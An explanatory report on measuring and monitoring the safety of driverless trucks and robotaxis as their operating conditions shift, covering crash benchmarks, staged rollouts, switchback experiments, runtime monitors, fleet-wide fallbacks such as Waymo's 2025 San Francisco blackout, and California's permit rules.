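The effect of matching the benchmark to where the cars drove changed as the service grew. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighborhood with fewer crashes than the rest of the city, so matching lowered the benchmark. Once the cars had spread to the northeast of the city, matching raised it. A citywide average would have overstated the fleet's safety early on and understated it later.

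The human crash benchmark for driverless trucks also needs to be adjusted for time of day. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the average, but only 1.5 percent of human miles are driven in those hours. A truck that runs around the clock at a steady speed drives a sixth of its miles then. If the human crash rate in those hours is four times the average, adjusting the benchmark to match the truck's hours raises it by about 46 percent.

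The results for cars are strong. Waymo counts 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the matched benchmark over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, found 81 percent fewer over about 50 million miles. Waymo's figure covers only surface streets and doesn't adjust for time of day.

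No human crash benchmark for heavy trucks on freeways appears to exist. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) calculates freeway benchmarks for passenger vehicles, using data from Texas and three other states. The rate of crashes with a reported injury ranged from 0.7 per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta, so a national average would mislead in both places. A truck benchmark would also need to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, since a fleet's own record counts its vehicles. The United States has about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's record with the crash rate would make the fleet look worse than it is.

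A matched benchmark can also hide harm that the fleet does to everyone. Suppose the trucks' incident rate on wet roads is 1.5 and the human rate is 3.0. If ruts worn by the trucks raise both by a third, to 2.0 and 4.0, the trucks' rate is still half the human rate, so the comparison shows no change. To detect the harm, an analyst needs human incident rates from before the trucks arrived or from a similar road without them.

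Another option is to compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does with federal incident reports and a national sample of human crashes. This doesn't require mileage, which most operators don't publish, but a high share of one crash type can be mistaken for a high rate. Waymo has only about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as the benchmark. Rear-end collisions still make up about 48 percent of its injury crashes, compared with 17 percent of the benchmark's, because its rates for other crash types are even further below the benchmark. The high share alone therefore doesn't show that other drivers misjudge the cars.

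### What half a million clean miles can show

Matching can't make up for a shortage of miles. After 500,000 miles without an incident, the 95 percent upper limit on the incident rate is 6 per million miles, by the 3/n rule used earlier. If 6.25 percent of those miles were on local streets, the limit for local streets is 96 per million, 16 times the rate assumed in the example. A single incident on a local street would raise that limit to about 150 per million.

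Waymo explains that once the human side of a comparison has over 100 million miles, adding more human data barely reduces the uncertainty, nearly all of which comes from the smaller driverless fleet. To show a rate below the 0.7 injury crashes per million miles on Phoenix's freeways, a fleet would have to drive about 4.3 million miles without an injury crash. Aurora had driven about a tenth of that distance by mid-2026.

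Detecting a change in a rate takes even longer. In the example, ruts raise the rate on wet highways from 1.5 to 2.0. The fleet would need about 41 million wet miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, even if the operator knew the old rate exactly. With 7.5 percent of miles wet, that is about 550 million miles in all. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 500 miles a day, would need 15 years, longer than the ruts took to form in the Texas simulations.

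Operators can instead count events that happen more often, such as hard braking or close cut-ins. A fleet that meets 10 cut-ins per 1,000 miles records about 500 in 50,000 miles, enough to notice a change of about 10 percent. However, Scanlon and colleagues found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes with pedestrians and cyclists make up a larger share of fatal crashes than of minor ones, so a good record in minor events may not predict a good record in serious ones. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of official data. Federal crash reports, for example, list incidents but not miles driven, so they are useful for spotting problems but insufficient for comparing fleets.

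### Simulated traffic that reacts

The simplest simulators replay recorded traffic. The other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the truck does, so if new software makes the truck leave a longer gap, no car responds by moving into it. A closed-loop simulator replaces the recording with simulated drivers who respond to the truck.

The result then depends on how strongly those drivers respond. In the earlier cut-in example, with a feedback slope of 0.4, retraining settles at 16.7 cut-ins per 1,000 miles. A replay of traffic from before the trucks arrived would show 10, however often the developer retrained. A closed-loop simulator would settle at 12.5 if its engineers assumed a slope of 0.2, and at 25 if they assumed 0.6. Simulation can therefore show which reactions would be dangerous, but not how people will react.

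There is little evidence that simulated people behave like real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviews research comparing simulated with real tests. Of the studies it covers, 107 compared sensor data or perception, 96 compared the automated vehicle's behavior, and only one compared the behavior of human participants.

Researchers are trying to close this gap with newer simulators. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which models how people respond as a collision develops, including when they react and how they brake. The mix of crashes it generated was closer to real crash statistics than those of competing methods, which supports using it to simulate ordinary emergencies. But data from past crashes can't show how commuters will behave after a year of driving beside driverless trucks.

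AI agents standing in for drivers may react in the opposite way from people. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports this result for a traffic warning given to both groups. In one test, the team replaced plain traffic figures with an advisory that carried a warning. In the next round, no agent in any run took the recommended road. Average travel times later settled at 91 to 96 minutes, compared with 70 to 74 in runs that used the plain figures throughout. An operator that relied on such agents to predict how motorists would respond to a sign on its trailers could predict the opposite of what motorists would do.

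### Staged rollout with forecasts on record

Only real traffic reliably shows how people react to driverless trucks. An operator can enter it in stages, adding trucks only after each stage has produced results. The operator learns much more from each stage if it writes down its predictions beforehand. Without that record, an analyst can blame almost any surprise on the weather, the season or roadworks.

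The forecast should give the share of miles and the incident rate for each condition separately, because errors in an overall figure can cancel. In the example, the reweighted forecast was 0.92 incidents per million miles. The fleet would also average 0.92 if local streets made up only 4 percent of its miles but had a rate of 9 instead of 6. The overall forecast would look perfect, even though the incident rate on local streets was 50 percent higher than forecast.

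A staged rollout has two main weaknesses. First, the operator can't randomize the order of the stages, so the effect of the added trucks gets mixed up with everything else that changes between stages. Second, a stage can be too short to show the full reaction. If the cut-in rate moves a tenth of the way toward its new level each quarter, as in the earlier example of slow adaptation, a three-month stage shows only a tenth of the reaction.

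### Switching whole corridors on and off

To prove that its trucks cause a change, an operator needs a comparison group that the trucks don't affect. Splitting the trucks on the same road into two groups doesn't create such a group. Suppose motorists react to what they have learned about driverless trucks in general, and the number of cut-ins per 1,000 miles is 10 plus 0.4 times the trucks' average forecast. If half the trucks run a cautious version that forecasts 20 cut-ins and half run a version that forecasts none, the average forecast is 10 and both groups meet 14 cut-ins. The test shows no difference between the versions, even though the rate would be 18 if every truck ran the cautious version and 10 if every truck ran the other.

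The solution is to switch the whole road between test conditions at once. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) describes a ride-hailing company that tests a fare of $2.20 per mile against $2.00. The company divides 20,000 ride requests into 20 blocks of 1,000 and randomly picks one fare for each block. All riders and drivers within a block face the same fare, but the 20,000 requests provide only 20 independent assignments.

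Effects can also carry over from one block to the next. When the fare changes, drivers are still where the old fare sent them. Liu and Zhong's test handles this in four steps:

1. Before assigning anything, the analyst joins neighboring blocks into sections.
2. After the experiment, the analyst keeps only the sections that had the same treatment throughout.
3. The analyst drops the start of each section, where the previous treatment may still have an effect.
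4. The analyst relabels the remaining sections at random many times and counts how often the difference is as large as the real one.

They also provide a test for how long the carryover lasts, which sets a lower limit on it.

On a highway, the main problem is carryover, where the effects of one section last into the next. With k sections and a fair coin, there are 2^k equally likely patterns of on and off, so the p-value (the chance of so large a difference if the trucks had no effect) can't fall below 1/2^k. Twelve weekly sections give 4,096 patterns. If motorists take weeks to adjust and the operator needs four-week sections, the same 12 weeks give only eight patterns, and the p-value can't fall below 12.5 percent, however large the effect. Even four weeks may be too short for commuters to forget that they can cut in front of the trucks, and ruts remain after the trucks leave. Switching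 therefore works for quick reactions, such as how motorists respond to a longer gap or a slower truck.

*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) proposes blocks of random length because equal blocks can line up with daily or weekly cycles. In the extreme case, alternating 12-hour blocks could put the trucks on the road every night and never by day.

To measure slow reactions, an operator could compare corridors that get driverless trucks with corridors that don't, over a year or more. If it picks three of six corridors at random, there are 20 possible choices, so the lowest possible p-value is 5 percent. But companies are unlikely to pick corridors at random, because they go where the freight and customers are. Freight may also move from the comparison corridors to the ones with driverless trucks, so the trucks would affect both groups.

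### A plan for one new corridor

An operator wants to run 50 driverless trucks on a new corridor. Each truck would make two one-way trips a day, and each trip would cover 240 highway miles and 16 local miles. All numbers in this example are invented.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that fixes in advance what the evidence should show and under which assumptions. Here the claim could be that, with up to 50 trucks on this corridor, the fleet has no more injury crashes per million miles than human-driven heavy trucks on the same roads at the same hours. The claim includes the fleet size because the result may not hold for 100 trucks. The contract also specifies who collects the data and who may check them.

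Injury crashes will be too rare to guide the early decisions, so the operator also needs to count frequent events that are plausibly linked to such crashes. Correa Jullian, D'Agostino and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vehicle Safety*, derive metrics for heavy automated vehicles by analyzing hazards, including those between the vehicle and its safety drivers or remote operators. In this plan, the operator counts cut-ins per 1,000 highway miles, hard braking, and near-misses at junctions.

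To measure the starting point, five trucks run the corridor for 12 weeks with observers aboard. Five more do the same on a similar highway that will get no driverless trucks. The operator logs the share of miles driven in each condition, and the highway agency measures the ruts on both roads.

To make the forecasts, engineers re-average the results from older corridors with the new shares. They also run a shift test on the new recordings, and if its classifier is right more than 60 percent of the time, they treat the re-averaged figure as a rough guess. They use a closed-loop simulator to produce forecasts for several strengths of reaction. An outside reviewer keeps a dated copy of everything.

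Trucks are added in stages of 12 weeks each. The two limits in the table apply if no incident happens during that stage. The forecast that includes other drivers' reactions assumes that each driverless truck raises the rate of cut-ins by 0.04 per 1,000 miles.

| Stage | Trucks | Miles | Upper limit per million miles | Upper limit on local streets | Cut-ins forecast, no reaction | Cut-ins forecast, reaction |
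|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 215,000 | 14 | 223 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 15 | 645,000 | 4.7 | 74 | 10 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 2,150,000 | 1.4 | 22 | 10 | 12 |

Each limit uses only the miles from its own stage. Combining the stages would give lower limits, but that is valid only if the incident rate doesn't depend on the number of trucks, which is what the plan is meant to find out. Even a third stage with no incidents would be modest evidence, because there would be a 14 percent chance of that result if the true rate were 0.92 incidents per million miles.

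The cut-ins are more informative. To remove the general trend, the operator divides the growth factor on the new corridor by the growth factor on the comparison road. If cut-ins rise by 20 percent on the corridor and 5 percent on the comparison road, the trucks account for a rise of about 14 percent (1.20 / 1.05 ≈ 1.14). Chance gives this ratio an error of about 4 percent, or more if cut-ins come in clusters. The 20 percent rise forecast for stage 3 would therefore be clear, but the 6 percent rise forecast for stage 2 would be inconclusive.

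The operator moves to the next stage only if the shares and the event rates are within the recorded ranges. If the local share is off but the rates are right, re-averaging is enough. If a rate is off, the engineers need a new forecast and the stage has to run again. A dry summer can't test the forecast for wet roads, so the operator may have to extend a stage into the rainy season. (Alarms for trucks already on the road are a separate matter.)

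For another 12 weeks, the operator varies only the trucks' following gap. Each Monday it tosses a coin to decide whether all 50 trucks keep a longer or a shorter gap, both within the safety case. It drops the first two days of each week from the analysis. This costs far less than taking the trucks off the road every other week, and the trucks' sensors keep recording throughout. The test shows how motorists respond to the gap within days, but not what they learn over months.

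To track the slow changes, the highway agency measures the ruts on both roads again every year, and the operator compares that year's wet-road results with those from the first year. If the operator later wants 100 trucks, it writes a new claim and forecast and runs another stage before relying on the results from 50.

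## What should the truck and its operator do when the domain has moved?

A driverless truck that runs into rain heavier than its software can handle has seconds to respond. Its operator may need days of fleet data to notice that heavy rain or close cut-ins have become more common, and months to change the software or the operational design domain (ODD). The operator also has to make decisions that no truck can make alone, such as where dozens of trucks should stop when one storm closes the highway to all of them.

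### Checking the limits

An ODD monitor compares live measurements with written limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets such limits for a self-parking car. It starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, traces the possible causes, and defines each cause in terms a sensor can measure. For example, it classifies rain as light below 0.25 cm an hour and heavy from 0.77 cm an hour, and it divides fog into five classes by visibility.

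They then use simulated trips to learn which combinations of conditions are safe. Engineers need to review the results, because the published rules conflict. One rule puts all speeds above about 44 km/h outside the domain, but another allows speeds above 57 km/h in the same light and fog if the rain stays below a limit.

Combined limits can let a truck slow down where a single limit would make it stop. In the earlier braking example, a truck that detects a stalled car at 200 meters can't stop in time from 75 mph on a wet road. From 60 mph it needs 180 meters, which leaves 20 meters, or about three quarters of a second, for the system to react. The monitor could cap the speed at 60 mph on wet roads and take the truck off the highway only in heavier rain. The rain limit for restarting should be lower than the limit for stopping, or the truck would stop and start repeatedly when the rain stays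 close to a single limit.

The monitor covers only conditions that engineers thought to list and can measure. A rain sensor, for example, doesn't show how deep the water is in a rut.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe two other kinds of monitor, using the example of an aircraft that finds the runway by camera. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ from the training data, even if they are inside the ODD. An out-of-model-scope monitor flags inputs that the model is likely to get wrong, however familiar they look. The same techniques often serve both purposes:

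| Technique | What it checks | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Whether the model gives its answer a high enough probability | Confident mistakes, which are common in neural networks |
| Reconstruction | How accurately a second network can compress and rebuild the image | Unfamiliar objects that happen to be easy to rebuild |
| Distance | How far the model's internal values are from those for the training data | Mistakes on familiar-looking scenes |
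| Activation range | Whether each internal value stays within the range recorded in training | Unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values |
| Consistency over time | Whether objects vanish or change type between frames | Mistakes that stay the same from frame to frame |

Distance detectors usually account for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose a scene is 2 units from the training average on each of two unrelated features, whose standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. It is then 1 standard deviation from the average on the first feature and 4 on the second, so its combined distance, called the Mahalanobis distance, is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. A detector with a limit of 3 would flag the scene.

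An input's familiarity doesn't determine whether it is safe, so *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) recommends judging a monitor by how well it catches wrong predictions. The remedy depends on the cause. A backup sensor can replace a faulty camera, but it doesn't help a model trained on pedestrians in summer clothes recognize people in winter coats.

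Every detector has to balance missed failures against false alarms. Suppose a truck checks one scene per second on a four-hour trip, or 14,400 scenes, and its model would fail on 10 of them. (All the rates here are invented.)

| Setting | Failures caught per trip | Failures missed per trip | False alarms per trip | False alarms per day, 200 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (0.1% false alarms) | 9 | 1 | 14 | About 5,800 |
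| Strict (0.01% false alarms) | 6 | 4 | 1.4 | About 580 |

If the truck pulled over at every alarm, the sensitive setting would stop it more than 20 times between Dallas and Houston. That setting is practical only if most alarms trigger a mild response, such as a longer following gap or a lower speed, and the truck pulls over only when an alarm persists or a second monitor also raises one.

Neither setting would reveal that a condition had gradually become more common. If the share of miles in work zones doubles from 3 to 6 percent, each work zone still looks like those in the training data, so the detector correctly passes every scene. The increase is visible only across many scenes. Hodge and colleagues therefore say that engineers have to look for trends across sets of samples as well as for individual odd ones.

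### Slowing down or pulling over

After a monitor raises an alarm, the truck can carry on with restrictions or seek a minimal risk condition. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, point out that this choice determines how much backup hardware the vehicle needs. They score the contribution of each sensor to a task from 0 to 1 and combine two sensors as

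combined score = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

If lidar scores 0.8 and radar 0.5, together they score 0.9. If the lidar fails, the score falls to 0.5. That could be enough for pulling over if the developer requires 0.4, but too little for driving on slowly if it requires 0.7. Ferreira and Fallahi also check each direction separately, because a forward-facing sensor can't show whether the lane to the right is free. They made up their scores to demonstrate the method, so real thresholds would have to come from tests. A developer that wants its trucks to drive slowly to the next exit will generally have to pay for more backup than one whose trucks only pull over.

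Trucks can also ask people for help. Aurora (2026) told Senator Edward Markey that its remote specialists can advise a truck, for instance at an unusual road closure, but can't drive it. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. That is better than waiting in the lane for an answer. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a vehicle that pauses in live traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't deserve to be classed as Level 4.

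### When every truck stops at once

Pulling over may be safe for one truck but unsafe when many do it at once. Suppose each truck makes two four-hour trips a day between Dallas and Houston, with trips spread evenly around the clock. A storm covers 60 of the 240 miles, and the truck stops along that stretch have ten free spaces in total. The operator has enough remote staff for an ordinary day, when each truck sends a request for help about once every five hours of driving or waiting, and each request takes three minutes to handle.

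| | 25 trucks | 200 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks on the highway at any time | 8 | 67 |
| Trucks inside the storm | 2 | 17 |
| Trucks without a parking space | 0 | 7 |
| Remote staff on duty | 2 | 5 |
| Average number of staff busy on an ordinary day | 0.25 | 2 |
| Longest wait if every truck in the fleet calls at once | 36 minutes | Almost 2 hours |

The seven trucks without a space have to stop on shoulders and exit ramps, where they may block tow trucks and ambulances. Both fleets can run identical software that works as designed.

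The staffing looks generous for either fleet as long as requests arrive independently. Larger fleets can then manage with fewer staff per truck, because some trucks need help when others don't. A storm removes that advantage because many trucks need help at once. Even if only the 17 trucks inside it request help, the last one waits nine minutes. Hiring enough staff for the worst hour would leave most of them idle on most days, so it's cheaper to have trucks that can reach a safe place unaided and to make sure there are enough such places.

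### San Francisco's power cut

A fallback can fail when many vehicles need it at once, as happened with Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer.

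Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to California's utilities commission:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and the cars cope without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up parking and recalling cars |

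Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says the total also includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but there were only 829 cars, so that figure evidently counts stops.

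According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026 that city emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

It isn't clear why the remote staff fell so far behind. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars. If staffing was similar in December and each request took 30 seconds, even 7,000 requests in one hour would have kept only 58 agents busy. There must have been more requests than crossings, longer calls, or fewer agents available for these requests. Waymo certifies its agents for particular tasks, and they also serve other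 cities. Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free the cars in the right order.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its fleet then grew too large for them. Waymo didn't cause the power cut, but it was responsible for how many cars were waiting for the same staff, and stalled cars added to the congestion that later cars had to handle.

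Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. At the March hearing, it described a triage system for urgent problems and more training for its hotline staff. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. That reduces stalls but also means fewer human checks at intersections. Waymo hasn't published how often a remote worker tells a car not to go, a figure needed to judge that tradeoff. None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey disclosed how often its remote staff step in, according to Axios.

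Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Later events support testing for more than another blackout. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show on July 4, 2026, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed. In November several stalled on flooded streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). An alert about dark signals doesn't help with either problem. A truck operator should therefore rehearse for any event in which many trucks need help at once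 and the staff or the phone network can't respond.

### Comparing the fleet with the tests

Over days, an operator can detect changes that no single truck notices. The simplest check compares each condition's share of miles with its share in testing. A common summary is the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring:

PSI = Σ (share now − share in testing) · ln(share now / share in testing).

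As a rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The earlier move from hubs to docks has a PSI of about 0.12, barely a moderate change, but the expected incident rate rose by almost half. The PSI doesn't account for how dangerous each condition is, so the operator should also recalculate the average incident rate, weighting each condition's old rate by its new share.

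Shares of miles can't reveal a higher rate within a condition, so the operator also has to count events. Suppose 25 trucks drive 12,500 miles a day and normally meet 10 cut-ins per 1,000 miles, or 125 a day. The operator wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 12, or 150 a day. It could use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses from day to day:

new total = old total + today's count − 138, or zero if that is negative.

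The 138 is about halfway between the normal count and the count the operator wants to detect. The alarm goes off when the total passes 40.

| Day | Cut-ins | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 0 |
| 2 | 133 | 0 |
| 3 | 149 | 11 |
| 4 | 158 | 31 |
| 5 | 146 | 39 |
| 6 | 151 | 52 (alarm) |

No single day in the table is extreme. An alarm set to go off when one day's count is more than three standard deviations above normal (159) would not have gone off that week.

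If cut-ins are independent, chance alone triggers the CUSUM alarm less than once in six years, and a real rise to 150 a day triggers it after about four days on average. A smaller rise, to 11 per 1,000 miles, takes more than three weeks to detect. A lower threshold would detect rises faster but cause more false alarms. Even at the current threshold, an operator that tracks 50 quantities this way could get seven or eight false alarms a year. But real cut-ins cluster on holidays and in bad weather, so the operator should test the threshold on past data. It should also scale the 138 to the miles driven each day.

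The operator should decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm. For this alarm, it could check the sensors and the counting software on the first day, compare the corridor with a similar road within a week, and add no trucks until it knows the cause. If close cut-ins have increased too, it could lower the trucks' speed at once.

Some results arrive too late for a daily alarm. The trucks' sensors can count a cut-in immediately, but a person may have to review a recording to decide whether hard braking was the truck's fault. Suppose reviewers finish 30 percent of cases in the first week and the rest over the next month. If faulty braking rises from 10 cases a week to 15, reviewers will have confirmed only 4.5 of the newest week's cases on average, which looks like an improvement. The operator has to compare that with the 3 cases confirmed at the same stage for earlier weeks. With numbers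 this small, the operator would still need several weeks to be sure.

Other changes, such as ruts that the trucks don't measure, leave no direct trace in the data. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring drift and operating domains under partial observation among the open research problems.

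### Changing the domain or the software

Once an operator confirms a change, the fastest remedy is to narrow the ODD. Regulators can also force an operator to narrow it. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

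Narrowing the ODD is quick but expensive. Suppose an operator has 200 trucks that each earn $1,000 a day and drive 8 percent of their miles on wet roads. If excluding wet roads cuts revenue by the same share, the operator loses about $5.8 million a year. The trucks also stop collecting evidence about rain, so the developer has to get the evidence for lifting the restriction from supervised runs or simulation.

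The developer can then improve the software. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, called a data flywheel. Software flags mistakes from the road, people or automatic tools correct the labels, and the developer retrains the model and releases it again. Waymo, for example, uses a separate model to flag poor driving in its recordings and feeds those cases into a simulator. If conditions are missing from the data, a developer can plan drives to record them in as few miles as possible. These drives can also cover docks that the planning software rejects, which would otherwise add no data to the flywheel.

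Before releasing the new software, engineers have to find every claim in the safety case that relied on the old conditions. If cut-ins have risen from 10 to 12 per 1,000 miles, they need to recheck the claims about following distance and braking, but probably not those about fire protection. This is quicker if they recorded each claim's assumptions and linked them to an alarm. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing an update strategy before deployment, covering how to respond to an alert, assess its effects and fix the cause. The new software may change how other drivers react, so the operator should release it in stages and keep the alarms running.

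### Limiting the fleet's own influence

An operator can also reduce the change that its trucks cause. In the earlier plan for a new corridor, each driverless truck added 0.04 cut-ins per 1,000 miles, so a cap of 50 trucks would hold the rate at 12. The cap would limit the operator's growth on what may be its most profitable road. If it sends the extra trucks elsewhere, their exposure changes too. A cap by one company also does little if others keep adding trucks. If drivers react to all driverless trucks alike, two companies with 50 each would bring the rate to 14.

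Limited parking is a separate reason for a cap. If a storm covers 60 miles of the highway and that stretch has ten free parking spaces, the highway can take 40 evenly spaced trucks at a time, or a fleet of 120 on the schedule used above. The operator could instead rent more spaces, which may well be cheaper than keeping 80 trucks off the road.

Programmed wander slows how fast ruts form but can't repair them, so it is worth starting before the highway agency measures any damage. The developer has to validate it and switch it off in strong crosswinds. The agency, which would save on repairs, might have to pay for the validation or make wander a condition of using the road.

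Dispatch rules are easier to change. In the earlier example of a storm forecast for 6 p.m. and a four-hour trip, an earlier cutoff for departures keeps a margin inside the ODD. Over 30 storm days a year, it has these effects:

| Last departure | Extra loads held back per year | Trucks caught by the storm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 p.m. | 0 | 20 |
| 1 p.m. | 30 | 5.5 |
| Noon | 60 | 0.7 |
| 11 a.m. | 90 | 0.04 |

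Moving the departure cutoff from 2 p.m. to 1 p.m. delays two loads for each truck it keeps out of the storm. Moving it from 1 p.m. to noon delays about six per truck, and moving it from noon to 11 a.m. delays about 44. If a delayed load costs $300, the three steps cost roughly $600, $1,900 and $13,000 for each truck kept out of the storm. An operator that puts the cost of a roadside stop at $5,000, including the risk to other motorists, should therefore send its last truck at noon. When the corridor has more trucks than parking spaces, each additional stop does more harm than the last, and an earlier cutoff may be worth the cost.

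## What do rules and standards require when the domain changes?

In the earlier example, a fleet moved from hubs to docks, and local streets rose from 0.8 to 6.25 percent of its miles. If its declared ODD already included those streets, California, Texas and the federal government do not require the company to report the new share or repeat a test. European rules come closer to requiring this.

| Rules | Status | Must the company tell anyone? | Must it test again? |
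|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since April 2026; a union is suing to repeal them | Only total miles, crashes and certain failures | Only after one of seven listed changes |
| Texas | Enforceable since May 28, 2026 | Only that it has added trucks | No |
| US federal crash reporting | In force; regulators proposed an extension in 2026 | Only about crashes | No |
| European Union | In force since 2022 | Probably, if safety in service differs from what the authority assessed | The authority may ask for it |
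| United Nations | Draft went to a vote in 2026 | Much as in the EU | Depends on the national authority |

### California's permits

In 2023, California's governor vetoed a bill to bar heavy driverless trucks (Mishra, 2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then worked on rules to allow them, and on April 28, 2026, it lifted its ban on autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds.

A developer must test with a driver, then without one, before deploying commercially. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 500,000 autonomous miles with a driver before driverless testing. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 500,000 without a driver before commercial deployment. Of each 500,000 miles, the developer must drive at least 100,000 in California. It can count miles from other states toward the rest if the operational design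 domain (ODD) there is comparable and it files the same reports.

The company must drive these miles "throughout the intended operational design domain" and in all the conditions it plans to operate in, but the rules set no minimum for any one condition. A fleet with 0.8 percent of its miles on local streets would reach 500,000 miles with only 4,000 there. By the 3/n rule, having no incidents in those 4,000 miles would rule out only rates above 750 incidents per million miles.

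After deployment, seven kinds of change require an amended permit. Two are a different SAE level of automation and a top speed more than 15 mph higher. The other five each have a close relative that needs no amendment:

| Needs an amended permit | Needs none |
|---|---|
| Using a new type of road | Driving far more on a type already in the permit |
| Entering a new geographic area | Moving trucks between permitted roads in the same area |
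| Driving at new hours or on new days | Moving most trips to the night, if the permit covers nights |
| Removing a restriction, such as one on heavy rain | Driving twice as often in permitted rain |
| Adding a new make or model of truck | Adding 100 trucks of a permitted model |

The amendment requires $3,275 in fees, an updated safety case and, for heavy trucks, 250,000 test miles. Five trucks that each drive 500 miles a day would take 100 days to cover that distance. Read literally, the rule requires an amendment if a company wants to start an hour earlier in the morning, but not if it moves half its freight from noon to midnight within its permitted hours.

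Moving a trip's end from a hub to a dock is harder to classify. Heavy trucks may drive only on specified routes. They may use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as hubs, shippers' facilities and fuel stations. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the definition of a direct route is meant to prevent unnecessary detours through residential areas, but a direct route to a dock may still include many more junctions than one to a hub. The rules don't define "geographic area", so whether a new dock near an approved route needs a permit amendment may depend on how the permit describes the area.

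One clause might cover more than the seven changes listed in Section 228.12. The department may suspend a permit if a company fails to report, within 10 business days, a change to the information in its application "under Section 228.12". The description of the safety case may include the expected fleet size, so a regulator could argue that a much larger fleet changes that information. But because the clause refers to Section 228.12, a company could reply that it must report only the seven changes listed there.

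The rules largely don't cover planning software. California's definition of the driving task excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations, and Texas's also excludes the choice of destinations. As long as trips stay within the permit, a company can therefore replace its planning software without amending anything, even though that software determines which storms its trucks encounter.

### What the California DMV can see

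During testing, companies send the DMV monthly reports of hard braking and of failures that made a driver take over. These reports give the time of each event and its latitude and longitude to four decimal places, or about 11 meters. The mileage reports give only each vehicle's total miles, split between testing with and without a driver.

The department therefore knows where events happen, but the required totals don't show how much the trucks drive there. If hard-braking reports from one highway rise from 20 a month to 40, the department can't tell from those totals whether the trucks are braking hard twice as often per mile or driving that highway twice as much.

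The braking reports also leave out many streets near docks, where exposure is likely to shift, because they cover only roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. To trigger a report, a truck must also slow at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, so the loaded truck in the earlier stopping example, which brakes at 3 meters per second squared, would never trigger one.

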